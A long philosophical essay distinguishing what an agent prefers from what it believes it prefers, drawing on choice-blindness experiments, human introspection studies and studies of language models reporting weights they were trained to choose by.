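# What an agent prefers and what it believes it prefers

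## The argument and the circularity problem

To prefer one thing to another is to rank it higher. Economists explain what people buy by their preferences, then use the same preferences to judge whether a policy has made those people better off. Decision theorists base their account of rational choice on preferences. Some moral philosophers hold that a person's life goes well to the degree that she gets what she prefers, usually with refinements about which preferences count. All of this work assumes that the person has a ranking, and much of it assumes that she knows what the ranking is.

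A person may not know what she prefers. People misjudge how much they care about money or their colleagues' opinions, and psychologists have produced such errors in the laboratory. One argument is that, because of these errors, we need a concept of "better" that does not depend on what a person currently believes she prefers. If those beliefs set the standard for what is better for her, they could never be wrong.

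### Saying, choosing and preferring

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, unlike the claim that X is simply better than Y. It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, which a want does not do.

A person's stated preference is what she says she prefers. Her revealed preference is the ranking an observer infers from her choices. In the simplest version, X ranks at least as high as Y if she ever chose X when she could have had Y. Her believed preference is the ranking she believes she has. Her actual preference is the ranking she has, whether or not she knows it.

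A person's words can misrepresent what she believes she prefers, and her choices can mislead an observer about what she actually prefers. Someone who tells a letting agent that she cares only about the rent may be bargaining. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023) illustrates the problem with choices in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, using a case from Francesco Guala. Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, but Tony would rather be at Pizza Vesuvio, which he wrongly believes is closed. The two men make the same choice from opposite rankings, so an observer who does not know what Tony believes will get his preference wrong.

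The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. On that view, revealed and actual preference cannot differ. Hausman objects that people also rank things they never get to choose between, such as the possible winners of an election. A defender can appeal to what the person would choose if she had the options. Hausman replies that a claim about what she would choose is a prediction, and that a disposition she has now makes it true.

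"I prefer the flat by the park" might report a disposition to choose: the speaker would take that flat if she believed she could have either. It might report a felt desire, which she can resist and which may never lead to a choice. Or it might report a judgement that the flat is the better one. Even that judgement is ambiguous, because "better" need not mean "better for me". In Hausman's example, Abigail prefers that the Republicans win the Senate, though she is convinced, correctly, that the result will not affect her own interests. Hausman himself treats a preference as a total ranking that covers everything the agent finds relevant to the choice, including moral commitments. He adds that such a ranking can rest partly on whim and collapse when the agent thinks harder.

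It is easier to be wrong about one's preferences in some of these senses than in others. An agent's disposition concerns what she would do in situations she has mostly never been in, so her guess about it can easily be wrong. Felt desires are mainly hard to forecast. *Preferences are confusing* claims that someone about to try a really unfamiliar food can hardly predict whether she will like it any better by introspection than by asking what share of foods she has liked so far. It is much harder to be wrong about one's own judgement. A woman who sincerely judges that the flat by the park is better does judge so, even if the flat is damp. Anyone who claims that people do not know their own preferences therefore needs to say which sense of "preference" they mean. The example that follows uses the disposition to choose.

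### A flat-hunter who is wrong about her weights

A woman choosing between two flats scores each out of ten on price and commute, with higher scores for cheaper flats and shorter journeys. The weight of a feature is how much it counts in a choice. In her choices, price has a weight of 0.7 and commute 0.3, but she believes that price has a weight of 0.3 and commute 0.7.

| | Price | Commute | Total on the weights she chooses by | Total on the weights she believes she has |
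|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Flat B | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Flat A's total is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5, and the other totals are calculated the same way. She actually prefers A but believes she prefers B.

An observer could recover her weights from her choices, but would need more than one. If *w* is the weight of price, flat A scores 3 + 5*w* and flat B scores 9 − 5*w*, so A leads whenever *w* is above 0.6. If she takes A over B, the observer learns only that *w* is above 0.6. If she also takes A over a third flat that scores 9 on price and 0 on commute, the observer learns that *w* is below 0.75, because that flat's total of 9*w* is less than 3 + 5*w* only in that range. Together, the two choices put *w* between 0.6 and 0.75, and further choices would narrow the range.

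The same arithmetic shows that someone can be quite wrong about her weights and still be right about what she prefers in every choice she actually faces. If she had believed that price counted for 0.9, she would have been off by 0.2 and would still have ranked A first. If she had believed 0.55, her error would have been smaller, but she would have ranked B first.

All this assumes that there is a stable weight to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a view on which people construct their overall preferences when someone elicits them, under the influence of context and framing. It also quotes Robert Nozick as saying that deciding assigns weights to reasons rather than discovering them. If that is true of the flat-hunter, she has no fixed weight of 0.7 to discover. She could still be wrong about which weights she would arrive at when comparing a given pair of listings, but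 that is a less substantial mistake. For now, this section assumes that her weights are stable.

### From being wrong to needing "better"

The argument has three steps.

1. People may not know their preferences in detail.
2. So the correct answer to "Which do you prefer?" can differ from the answer a person gives.
3. So we need a concept of "better", independent of what the person now believes about herself, to tell the correct answer from the answer given.

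The flat-hunter example supports the two opening claims. She honestly answers "B", but if the question is about which flat she is disposed to choose, the correct answer is "A".

Vladimir Nesov defended the distinction between correct and given answers in a long exchange in the comments under *The utility curve of the human population* on LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI. The dispute was about whether a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, can represent what a human being prefers. His opponent thought it could not. If we draw an arrow between two situations whenever a person prefers one to the other, then for any real person some arrows will be missing and others will form loops. A utility function allows no gaps or loops, so the arrows have to be changed to fit one. Every way of doing this alters a different part of the original preferences, and the opponent saw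 no reason to believe that one of them is right.

Preferences can easily form a loop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent comparing three boxes, each with a red, a green and a blue Christmas ornament. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, she finds the other balls equally attractive.

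Nesov answered that his opponent had confused preference with choice, which is prone to whim. His opponent replied, "Whims are all we can observe". Nesov then gave two reasons for looking past what people say and do. First, a yes-or-no question in English stands in for a comparison between whole courses of the world, or whole strategies for acting in it, which are too big for a person to comprehend. This simplification loses precision even if nobody makes a mistake. Second, the person answering can be wrong. Nesov wrote, "The concept of correct answer is distinct from the concept of answer actually given", and compared the error to noise in a signal: we don't have to define a signal as signal plus noise just because it is noisy.

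Nesov's opponent asked for at least a conceptual way to tell signal from noise, and asked whether Nesov also believed in an ideal market price that real trading contaminates. Many people would say that a price exists only in the trades, so removing the trading as noise leaves no price. If preferences are like that, cleaning them up does not uncover anything. Nesov said that he did not understand market prices well enough to use the analogy and had no solution to propose. He claimed only that people have a strong intuition that errors occur, and that if he understood that he had made one, he would prefer that his mistaken response not count as correct by definition. He thought it was trivial, starting from physics, to define "the answer actually given" precisely, but that doing the same for "the correct answer" was a large part of the work on friendly AI, the project of building AI that does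 good by human standards.

Nesov is right that what an agent prefers and what it believes it prefers are two distinct concepts, and the flat-hunter example is enough to show it. But he has not met his opponent's demand, because having two concepts does not tell anyone how to apply them. His closing appeal is also weaker than it looks, because it rests on how he would prefer others to treat his answers. That is itself a preference he believes he has, so it can hardly establish a standard independent of such beliefs.

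The very large questions raise a further worry. Hausman agrees that a fully consistent ranking would have to rank complete states of the world, because whether Jack wants one scoop of ice cream or two depends on his dinner, his diet and the suit he is wearing. He concludes that nobody has a complete ranking of such states, and that economists who assume one are idealizing. If so, people have no actual preference about many of the questions Nesov most wanted to answer, and a "correct answer" to one of those would have to be something other than an accurate report of a preference.

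Welfare economists have had the same dispute. Some treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The opponent makes roughly the same complaint about the ideal price. *The econ within or the econ above* (2022) examines how plausible the reconstruction is and notes that there is no explicit consensus on what the purified preferences are supposed to be.

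### The circle

Suppose we try to do without an independent standard of better. A standard of better is whatever we use to say that one option, or one revision of a preference, is an improvement for the flat-hunter. We could use her self-model as the standard instead. Her self-model is her whole picture of herself, including her believed preferences and her view of which of her impulses are errors. "Better for her" would then mean "ranked higher by her present beliefs about herself". This proposal is appealing because nobody else gets to tell her what to want.

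In May she believes that commute has the greater weight, so B is better for her and she makes no mistake when she signs for it. In June she goes through her old shortlists, notices that she nearly always chose the cheap flat, and changes her mind about her weights. Now A is better for her, and she says that she got it wrong in May. By the definition she did not, because her self-model in May ranked B higher, and nothing she found in the shortlists changes that. The change in her self-model also changed the meaning of "better for her".

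In general form:

- X is better than Y for an agent at a time exactly when her self-model at that time ranks X above Y.
- She is mistaken about which is better exactly when the ranking in her self-model differs from the ranking by what is better for her.
- Substituting the definition, she is mistaken exactly when the ranking in her self-model differs from itself.

That cannot happen, so she cannot be mistaken. The June revision took her from the right answer to a wrong one by her May beliefs, and from a wrong answer to the right one by her June beliefs. The same is true of any revision. If she had banged her head in June and come to believe that only ceiling height matters, the new belief would be wrong by the old standard and right by the new one, just like the belief she reached by studying her shortlists. This circularity problem would leave us no ground for calling one change a correction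 and the other an injury.

Under this definition, her weighting cannot be mistaken, but she can still be wrong about the flats. B may be further from her office than advertised, or she may have added up the scores wrongly. The definition is also awkward for anyone modest. If she believes that she might currently be giving price too little weight for her own good, the definition makes that belief false, even though it is one of the most sensible in her self-model.

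### The missing step

The definition does not remove one of her errors. She overestimates how much commute counts in her choices, and this is true however we define "better".

This exposes a gap in the argument. A person is wrong about a preference when her belief about it does not match the facts, and those facts can be purely psychological. The 0.7 is a fact about how the flat-hunter chooses, just as six and a half hours may be a fact about how long she sleeps. If she thinks she sleeps eight hours, she is wrong, and we can say so without a theory of good sleep. The distinction between the correct answer and the answer given therefore requires, by itself, only facts about her preferences that do not depend on her beliefs about them, which is a much weaker requirement than a concept of "better".

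A critic might answer that we want to know which flat she would do well to take, as well as having an accurate description of her. That is a fair thing to want, but the first two steps of the argument did not raise that question. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. Its example is a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares. In surveys, workers on average rate such shares as less risky than a diversified fund, so the worker's choice probably reflects some confusion about risk as well as her preferences. Yet even here, much of the remedy is to correct her beliefs about risk, and theories that define a person's good as what she would want with full information start from this kind of correction.

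When a person's dispositions conflict and we have to give some of them less weight, it is hard to avoid using a standard of what counts as better. Beshears and colleagues give the example of an investment that lowers a person's well-being by 4 units when she makes it and raises it by 6 one period later. She gives anything in the future half the weight of the present. Well in advance, she halves both figures, gets −2 + 3 = 1, and plans to invest. When the day comes, only the gain is still in the future, so she halves only that, gets −4 + 3 = −1, and backs out. Her two rankings are each perfectly regular, and watching her for longer would only confirm them both. Beshears and colleagues conclude that her choices cannot be a reliable guide to her interests here, and that we need further normative assumptions.

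The flat-hunter can end up in the same position. Suppose the weight she gives to price drops to 0.5 after a bad journey home. On those evenings flat B leads by 6.5 to 5.5, and on all others flat A leads by the same margin. Averaging the two weights gives 0.6, which produces an exact tie, and we would still have to justify averaging. If we call the effect of the bad journey a bias, meaning an influence on her choice that we count as an error and not as part of what she values, then A wins. But if we decide that she appreciates what the commute is like only on the bad evenings, then B wins. Her weights on the two kinds of evening do not settle which description is right. If we use her own opinion to settle it, we are relying on her self-model again, and the argument is circular.

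We could instead say that she has no single preference between the flats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incomplete rankings that can be completed in only one way, because the agent has a complete ranking to discover, from those that can be completed in several ways. A flat-hunter with a steady weight of 0.7 who has not yet worked out what she prefers has the first kind. One whose weight changes with the trains seems closer to having the second. Saying that she has no single preference requires no standard of what is better, but it means giving up the idea that she has a correct answer to find. Nesov's opponent could accept that, but I doubt that Nesov could.

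How much the argument establishes therefore depends on whether real errors about oneself are mostly like misreading a steady weight or like having to decide which of two conflicting weights is one's own. This has to be tested case by case. The easiest place to start is the laboratory, where an experimenter can check a person's account of her choice against the choice itself.

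## Swapped photographs and measured weights: experiments on self-knowledge

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what drives most of their choices, and that their explanations are mostly guesses made after the fact. The article became famous, but in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues pointed out that no research programme had continued its experiments. The classic experiments could show a mismatch between what a group of people did and how its members explained it, but not which members had got their own reasons wrong.

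### Explaining a choice one never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) solved that problem with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid one across the table. Usually it was the photograph the participant had chosen. On some trials it was a duplicate of the other one, which the experimenter had hidden behind the visible pictures, so the participant picked up the face they had just rejected. The experimenter then asked why they had chosen it.

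Each participant judged 15 pairs. The experimenter swapped the photographs in three of them, and also asked for reasons on three ordinary trials for comparison. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% including those they mentioned in an interview afterwards. Participants who could look for as long as they liked noticed more swaps than those who had two or five seconds. But even when the two faces looked very different, these participants noticed no more than 27% at the time. The researchers called this failure to notice the swaps choice blindness.

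After a swap, some people justified their choice with a feature that only the face in their hand had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman explained that she liked dark hair. Others described the face they had really chosen, such as by praising a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Others gave reasons too general to fit one face better than the other. Three raters, who did not know which trials were swaps, scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between those for real choices and those given after a swap. Participants questioned their own motives slightly more often after a swap, but did so in only 5% of those reports.

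Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of their results, that people make up their ordinary explanations too. The similarity between ordinary explanations and those given after a swap does not establish this. People can describe a false memory as confidently as a real one, and that doesn't make the real memory less accurate. On ordinary trials, nobody knows what made a participant choose one face over the other, so nobody can check her explanation.

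### What the participants got wrong

A participant who misses the swap is wrong about which photograph she chose. If she then cites the dark hair of the woman she rejected as her reason, she is also wrong about why she chose. But she could make both mistakes and still know whom she finds more attractive, just as someone can correctly say that he prefers tea to coffee and give a bad reason for it. The false explanations are therefore poor evidence that people misjudge their preferences. Better evidence is that participants defended the face they had rejected as the one they liked more.

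Even this may not be much of a mistake if the two faces appealed to them almost equally. Someone who barely cares which of two photographs she gets has little reason to remember which one she asked for. The 2005 experiment varied how alike the faces looked, which made no difference to how many swaps people noticed, but two women who look nothing alike can still be equally attractive.

Other options are harder to confuse. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) asked supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers before the shoppers tasted or smelled their choice again. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was swapped for bitter grapefruit. Some of those who missed that switch may have liked both flavours equally, but it would be odd if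 most did.

Another experiment, in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, used ratings instead of choices. In it, 88 people gave ratings on a scale from "not sympathetic" to "sympathetic". The researchers altered three ratings for each person, and participants noticed 40.5% of the changes. The rate was hardly higher, at 41.6%, for changes that moved a rating across the midpoint of the scale. This is some evidence against near-indifference as the reason people miss changes, though a small change can move a rating across the midpoint if it started close by.

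A more direct test is to let people choose again. If they were indifferent between the two faces, their second choice should match the first about half the time.

### Choosing again after a swap

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, repeated the card trick with 40 new participants and 15 pairs of faces. The experimenter asked participants to explain their choices on six pairs and swapped the photographs in three of those, picked at random. After explaining each choice, participants rated both faces out of ten for attractiveness. They then went through all the pairs again without any swaps, and finally rated every face on its own. They noticed a third of the swaps, at the time, when they saw the other photograph during the ratings, or when the experimenter questioned them at the end.

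| First round | Chose the same face again | Rating lead of the face first chosen, straight afterwards | Rating lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 93.3% | 1.49 | 1.2 |
| Swap, all trials | 56.6% | −0.35 | 0.2 |
| Swap, noticed | 82.5% | −0.04 | 0.5 |
| Swap, unnoticed | 43.8% | −0.5 | 0.09 |

The 93.3% figure would be unlikely if participants had been indifferent. It may somewhat overestimate how firm their original preferences were, since they had also explained their choice and might have wanted to be consistent. In a second experiment without the ratings, the figure for ordinary trials was 83.3%, still well above the 50% expected by chance.

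The swaps changed what people chose. The experimenter assigned them at random, so weak preferences should have been about equally common on swapped and ordinary trials and cannot explain the fall from 93.3% to 56.6%. The 43.8% for unnoticed swaps is less reliable evidence, because people with weak preferences may be the ones who fail to notice. Participants who missed the swap split almost evenly in the second round, and at the end they still rated the face they had first chosen slightly higher. The false belief seems to have cancelled their preference more than reversed it.

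Random assignment also avoids a problem that had undermined earlier research on whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual experiment, people rated a set of paintings, chose between two they had ranked close together, and rated the whole set again. The chosen painting rose and the rejected one fell. But as Johansson and colleagues recount, Chen and Risen showed in 2010 that the same gap appears when people choose after both ratings, too late for the choice to affect them. Chen and Risen assumed that people have stable preferences and that each rating measures them with some noise. A person's choice then indicates which painting she liked more all along, and chance changes in her ratings are more likely to favour that painting. In the card trick, the experimenter decides which face she will believe she chose, so her belief doesn't indicate which face she liked more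 beforehand.

Longer viewing could also explain the change in preference, because people who receive the wrong photograph look at it for longer, and people tend to like what they have seen more of. To test this, the second experiment had 20 participants hold either the chosen or the rejected photograph for ten seconds, without any deception. They repeated their first choice 88.3% of the time after looking at the chosen face and 78.3% after looking at the rejected one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another 20 participants went through the usual trick and repeated their first choice only about 61% of the time after a swap. Longer viewing might still account for part of the effect. Each group was small, and the statistical tests treated all six trials from each participant as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

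### People who notice and say nothing

In all these experiments, researchers counted a swap as noticed only if the participant mentioned it. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a replication with 32 people in Singapore, participants objected to 16.9% of swaps immediately, about the same rate as in the 2005 experiment. Twelve people objected to at least one swap. When the researchers asked at the end whether there had been any problems, another 12 described something wrong with the pictures, so three quarters of the participants had noticed something. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* challenges the counting method more strongly, using pupil measurements and behaviour to argue that many participants detect the false outcome without reporting it.

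If so, many of these people were never wrong about their preferences. They knew which face they liked but defended the other, perhaps out of politeness, so their stated preference differed from what they correctly believed they preferred.

Johansson and colleagues think this unlikely. In their own eye-tracking study, then in preparation, participants' pupils widened when they reported a swap but not when they failed to report one. The two sets of pupil findings are difficult to reconcile. The repeated choices are stronger evidence. Participants who said they had noticed a swap mostly chose their original face again. Anyone who noticed but kept quiet out of politeness would have had to keep pretending through a second round of choices, and most of the silent participants probably did not do that. Still, the proportion of swaps that people report is probably a poor estimate of the proportion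 they detect.

### Preferences made on the spot

Another interpretation is that the participants had no settled preference to misreport. If people construct their preferences when asked for them, a participant would have had no ranking of the two women before seeing the photographs. The participant would have formed one from whatever caught their eye, then formed a new one when the experimenter handed them the wrong photograph.

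Johansson and colleagues discuss a blunter version, on which anyone who accepts the swap never had a preference. They object that it would make many surveys meaningless. In another of their experiments, people in Sweden noticed only about half of the reversals to their answers on prominent moral issues. On this view, half the population would have no articulated attitude to the most visible moral questions of the day. A defender could accept this, since many people answer questions they have hardly thought about. She would find it harder to explain why participants in the face experiment, when nobody misled them, made the same choice again 93.3% of the time.

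The constructed-preference view can explain why a participant ranks the same faces consistently. If she makes up a ranking each time from the same two faces and with the same habits of attention, she will usually arrive at the same one. But then she is reliably disposed to choose one face over the other, so in the dispositional sense of "preference" she has had one all along. Whether she retrieves the ranking or rebuilds it each time is a question about psychological mechanism, and it matters most when small changes in the situation lead her to a different ranking, because then no single disposition explains her answers.

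A person can be wrong even about a preference she has just invented. Once she points to the woman on the left, she has ranked that woman higher, and a few seconds later she gets this wrong. She is therefore mistaken about her choice even if the constructed-preference view is correct. That view casts doubt only on the further claim that she misjudged a lasting preference.

The view is also more plausible for some preferences than for others. In *Preference Change through Choice*, Johansson, Hall and Chater (2012) joke that no experimental trick could persuade someone to like a death sentence. A trick that works for preferences about strangers' faces and jam does not show that people make up everything they care about as they go along.

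In the follow-up, Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception theory, which holds that people learn what they like partly by observing what they do, much as an outsider would. A participant thinks she chose the woman on the right, concludes that she must like her, and comes to like her more. Her belief about what she prefers has then helped to create the preference, so a belief that was false when she formed it can be true by the second round.

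This makes it harder to test beliefs about preferences against the preferences themselves, because the belief can change the preference being measured. But the belief can still be wrong. The experimenter has a record of where the participant pointed, so he can say that she reasoned from a false premise.

### Estimating weights from a hundred choices

Photographs of faces come with no list of features, and participants explained each choice only once. People might describe their choices better when they choose repeatedly between options with clearly labelled features. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, using choices much like the flat-hunter's. Participants made 100 choices, each between two hypothetical homes to rent. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby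 traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute. Another group did the same with real films, and had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

To check these reports, the researchers needed to estimate the weights from the choices. The flat-hunter never wavered, so each of her choices put a firm limit on the weight of price. Real people sometimes take the option that their own weights rank lower, so a single choice can only make some weights more probable than others. A standard formula gives the probability that someone takes option A over option B:

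P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(U_A − U_B)))

U_A and U_B are the weighted totals of the two options, and *k* measures how closely the person's choices follow them. At *k* = 0 she is equally likely to choose either option, and when *k* is very large she almost always chooses the one with the higher total.

For example, suppose home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.25 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.3 and 0.75. A participant who gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen a weight of 0.20 has totals of 0.425 for A and 0.375 for B. With *k* at 10, she chooses A with a probability of 0.62. A participant with those two weights swapped has totals of 0.2875 and 0.6225, and chooses A with a probability of only 0.03. Choosing A is therefore about 18 times as likely with the size-heavy weights as with the kitchen-heavy ones. A computer can repeat this calculation for all 100 choices and every combination of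 nine weights to find the combination that best fits the choices.

People do not always add up weighted scores, though. Some consider only one attribute, some weight several attributes equally, and others note which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of these shortcuts, alone and in combination, for a total of six possible methods of choosing. Only 40% of participants used the full method of graded weights and scores. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, so they may have underestimated people's self-knowledge. In a check on simulated choosers with known weights, the fitting procedure recovered those weights almost perfectly.

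They then correlated each participant's nine reported weights with her nine fitted weights. A correlation of 1 means the reported weights rise and fall exactly in line with the fitted ones, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
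| Average correlation without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Identified their method correctly (chance is 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These are high figures. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and the average guess was 0.44, with only three guessing as high as 0.80. About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to remember and report, but excluding these participants lowers the averages only slightly. People knew much less about their method than about their weights, and some individuals did worse than chance on either measure.

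Participants could have worked out their weights by remembering their choices, without any special insight into their own minds. To test this, Morris and colleagues gave a new group of people the complete record of another participant's choices and paid them according to how accurately they identified that person's weights. These observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the choosers'. Observers could tell a good deal from the choices alone, but the choosers knew something more. The choosers may have introspected or drawn on other knowledge about themselves, such as memories of moving house. Morris and colleagues think such knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate, but they do not claim to have ruled this out.

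A high correlation can hide errors that matter, since someone who reported every weight at half its true size would still have a correlation of 1. Morris and colleagues therefore also measured the average gap between reported and fitted weights, on a scale from −1 to 1, and found 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films. But as the flat-hunter's case showed, the size of an error does not determine whether it changes a ranking, so we cannot infer from an average gap how often people would have chosen the wrong home by following their reported weights.

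The conditions were also favourable to self-knowledge. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the tables named every attribute that could matter. When viewing a real home, a tenant may respond to the smell of the stairwell without counting it as a feature. The choices had low stakes, and the models assumed that each person used the same weights throughout. However, if the models failed to capture how people chose, the participants would tend to look less accurate than they were.

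None of this refutes the constructed-preference view. A participant who had never thought about kitchens could decide during the first few choices that kitchens matter, follow that rule for the rest, and accurately report a real weight that she had only just formed. Morris and colleagues concede that the weights people use in such a task may not match those they would use when renting a home.

The results undermine any general claim that people don't know their own preferences. They are compatible with choice blindness, because knowing how much one cares about traffic is a different skill from remembering which of two strangers' faces one pointed to. But the flat-hunter now looks unusual, at least among people who compare homes in tables.

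### Language models with weights that researchers chose

Researchers have to infer the weights from choices when they study people, but with a language model they can decide the weights in advance and train the model to choose accordingly. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, including Morris, did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, in *Self-Interpretability* (2025).

The researchers set up 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. They then trained the models on 50 example choices for each character, without showing the weights. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so a model could not guess the weights from common sense.

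The researchers next had the models make new choices and estimated the weights from these, as Morris and colleagues had done with people. The estimates correlated with the weights the researchers had chosen at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked. In separate conversations, where the models could not look back at any choices, the researchers asked how heavily each attribute counted. The reported weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights estimated from the models' choices. Answers from versions of the models without the training were almost unrelated to those weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01.

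The researchers compared the model's reports with weights estimated from its choices, rather than with the weights they had set, because a model may learn Macbeth's weights imperfectly. If they intended a weight of 80 for ceiling height and the model chooses as though it were 60, then "60" is the accurate report. They set the weights at random to rule out guessing.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the weights more accurately, using the correct weights for half of the characters. When tested on the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The improvement also carried over to 100 new characters for whom the researchers had set no weights, so the models chose based on their own assumptions about what each character would like. For these characters, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

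Plunkett and colleagues note that this is close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people. The comparison is rough, because the human figure averages a separate correlation for each person over nine attributes, and many of those people had only one attribute to report. The models had to keep apart 500 weights belonging to 100 characters. It is also unclear whether any of these weights were the models' own preferences, since a model that reports how Macbeth chooses condos is describing a role, even if the same model plays that role.

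In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the experiment on open models, whose inner workings researchers can inspect. The five models came from the Qwen3 family and ranged from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. All five learned to choose according to the new weights, but only the largest showed signs of reporting them accurately. The reports of two middle-sized models correlated negatively with their choices, and the researchers could not explain why.

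Reports also became accurate later than choices did. In a more carefully tuned version of the largest model, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones after 1,000 steps of training, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those behind its choices. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report anything. A model can therefore choose by consistent weights but describe them badly, then later describe them well while its choices change relatively little.

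Atkinson and colleagues also looked for the cause. They compared 32 pairs of models that chose almost equally well, each pairing an accurate reporter with an inaccurate one. In the accurate reporters, the same layer of the network mattered most for choosing and for reporting, while in the inaccurate ones the layer that mattered most for choosing came 11 layers later. Their overall measure of overlap between the two tasks averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, but some accurate reporters scored too low to be told apart from inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these low scorers might be "correct confabulators", whose reports are right but do not come from the process that drives their choices. A participant in the photograph experiment who gives the right reason for an ordinary choice could be doing the same thing.

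Researchers disagree about whether any of these results show introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a system to represent its own internal states, and that accurate answers alone cannot show that it does. They credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against guessing, but note that the models may be drawing on stored knowledge about themselves rather than monitoring a decision as it happens. Plunkett and colleagues had already acknowledged that training a model to choose by certain weights might also have taught it to state them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable. It cites their results alongside an experiment in which adding a single vector to a model's internal activity was enough to produce both risk-seeking choices and awareness of them,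 and concludes that such self-knowledge is partly introspective.

How a person arrives at a self-report doesn't affect whether it is correct, but it does affect how far to trust her next one. Someone who consults a stored description of herself will keep giving the old answer after her weights have changed, while someone who can observe her weights directly will not.

As with the flat-hunter, researchers could call these reports wrong without deciding which weights were better or how high Macbeth's ceilings should be.

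## A first taste of ant larvae: learning about one's own values

The experimenters who swapped photographs had a record of which face each participant had pointed to, but someone who wonders what she wants usually has no such record. She does have her reactions to the things she tries. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) argue in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* that people treat these reactions as evidence about their values.

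In their example, a diner tries escamoles for the first time, enjoys the taste and concludes that the dish is good. Then someone tells her that escamoles are ant larvae. She pictures herself eating them as they squirm, feels disgusted and thinks less of the dish. Someone else tells her that they are very healthy. She already values health, so she thinks better of the dish to the extent that she believes the speaker, though this time she has no particular feeling. Later, she thinks it over. She knows she recoils automatically from putting insects in her mouth, so she decides her disgust is poor evidence of what she values. She partly restores her opinion of the dish, though the larvae may still revolt her a little.

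### Learning and learning about

Wentworth and Lorell use "reward" for the bodily signal behind such liking and disgust. They also distinguish "learning" from "learning about". A system learns if its behaviour adapts to its surroundings. It learns about something if it represents that thing and revises the representation to match it.

A simple program can learn a good deal without learning about anything. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes a basic method called Q-learning, which gives each action a score and adjusts it after every reward. Without the part that looks ahead to later rewards, the rule is:

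new score = old score + α × (reward − old score)

The number α sets how fast the score moves. Suppose α is 0.1, escamoles start with a score of 2, and the first taste brings a reward of 10. The score rises to 2.8. If a wave of disgust then counts as a reward of −10, the score falls to 1.52. These changes affect how often the program chooses the dish, but it cannot take into account that a reflex caused the disgust, because it has no beliefs about where rewards come from. The diner can take this into account, so she must be doing more than the program does.

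Wentworth and Lorell's main evidence that people learn about their values is how people talk about them. Someone who says she thought she wanted something until she tried it is admitting that she had a false belief about what she wanted. People often talk this way instead of saying that they used to feel one urge and now feel another. This is decent evidence that people have beliefs about their values, but weaker evidence that there is anything for those beliefs to match. As Wentworth and Lorell point out in a footnote, someone can have beliefs about where a dog is even if the dog does not exist.

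They use "values" to mean a high-level structure in a person's mind. What she says she prefers, what she chooses and how good she feels at the moment are useful proxies for it that sometimes fail. The structure corresponds to her actual preferences, and her estimate of it corresponds to her believed preferences. Reward is distinct from both, since she can feel disgust at a dish she values.

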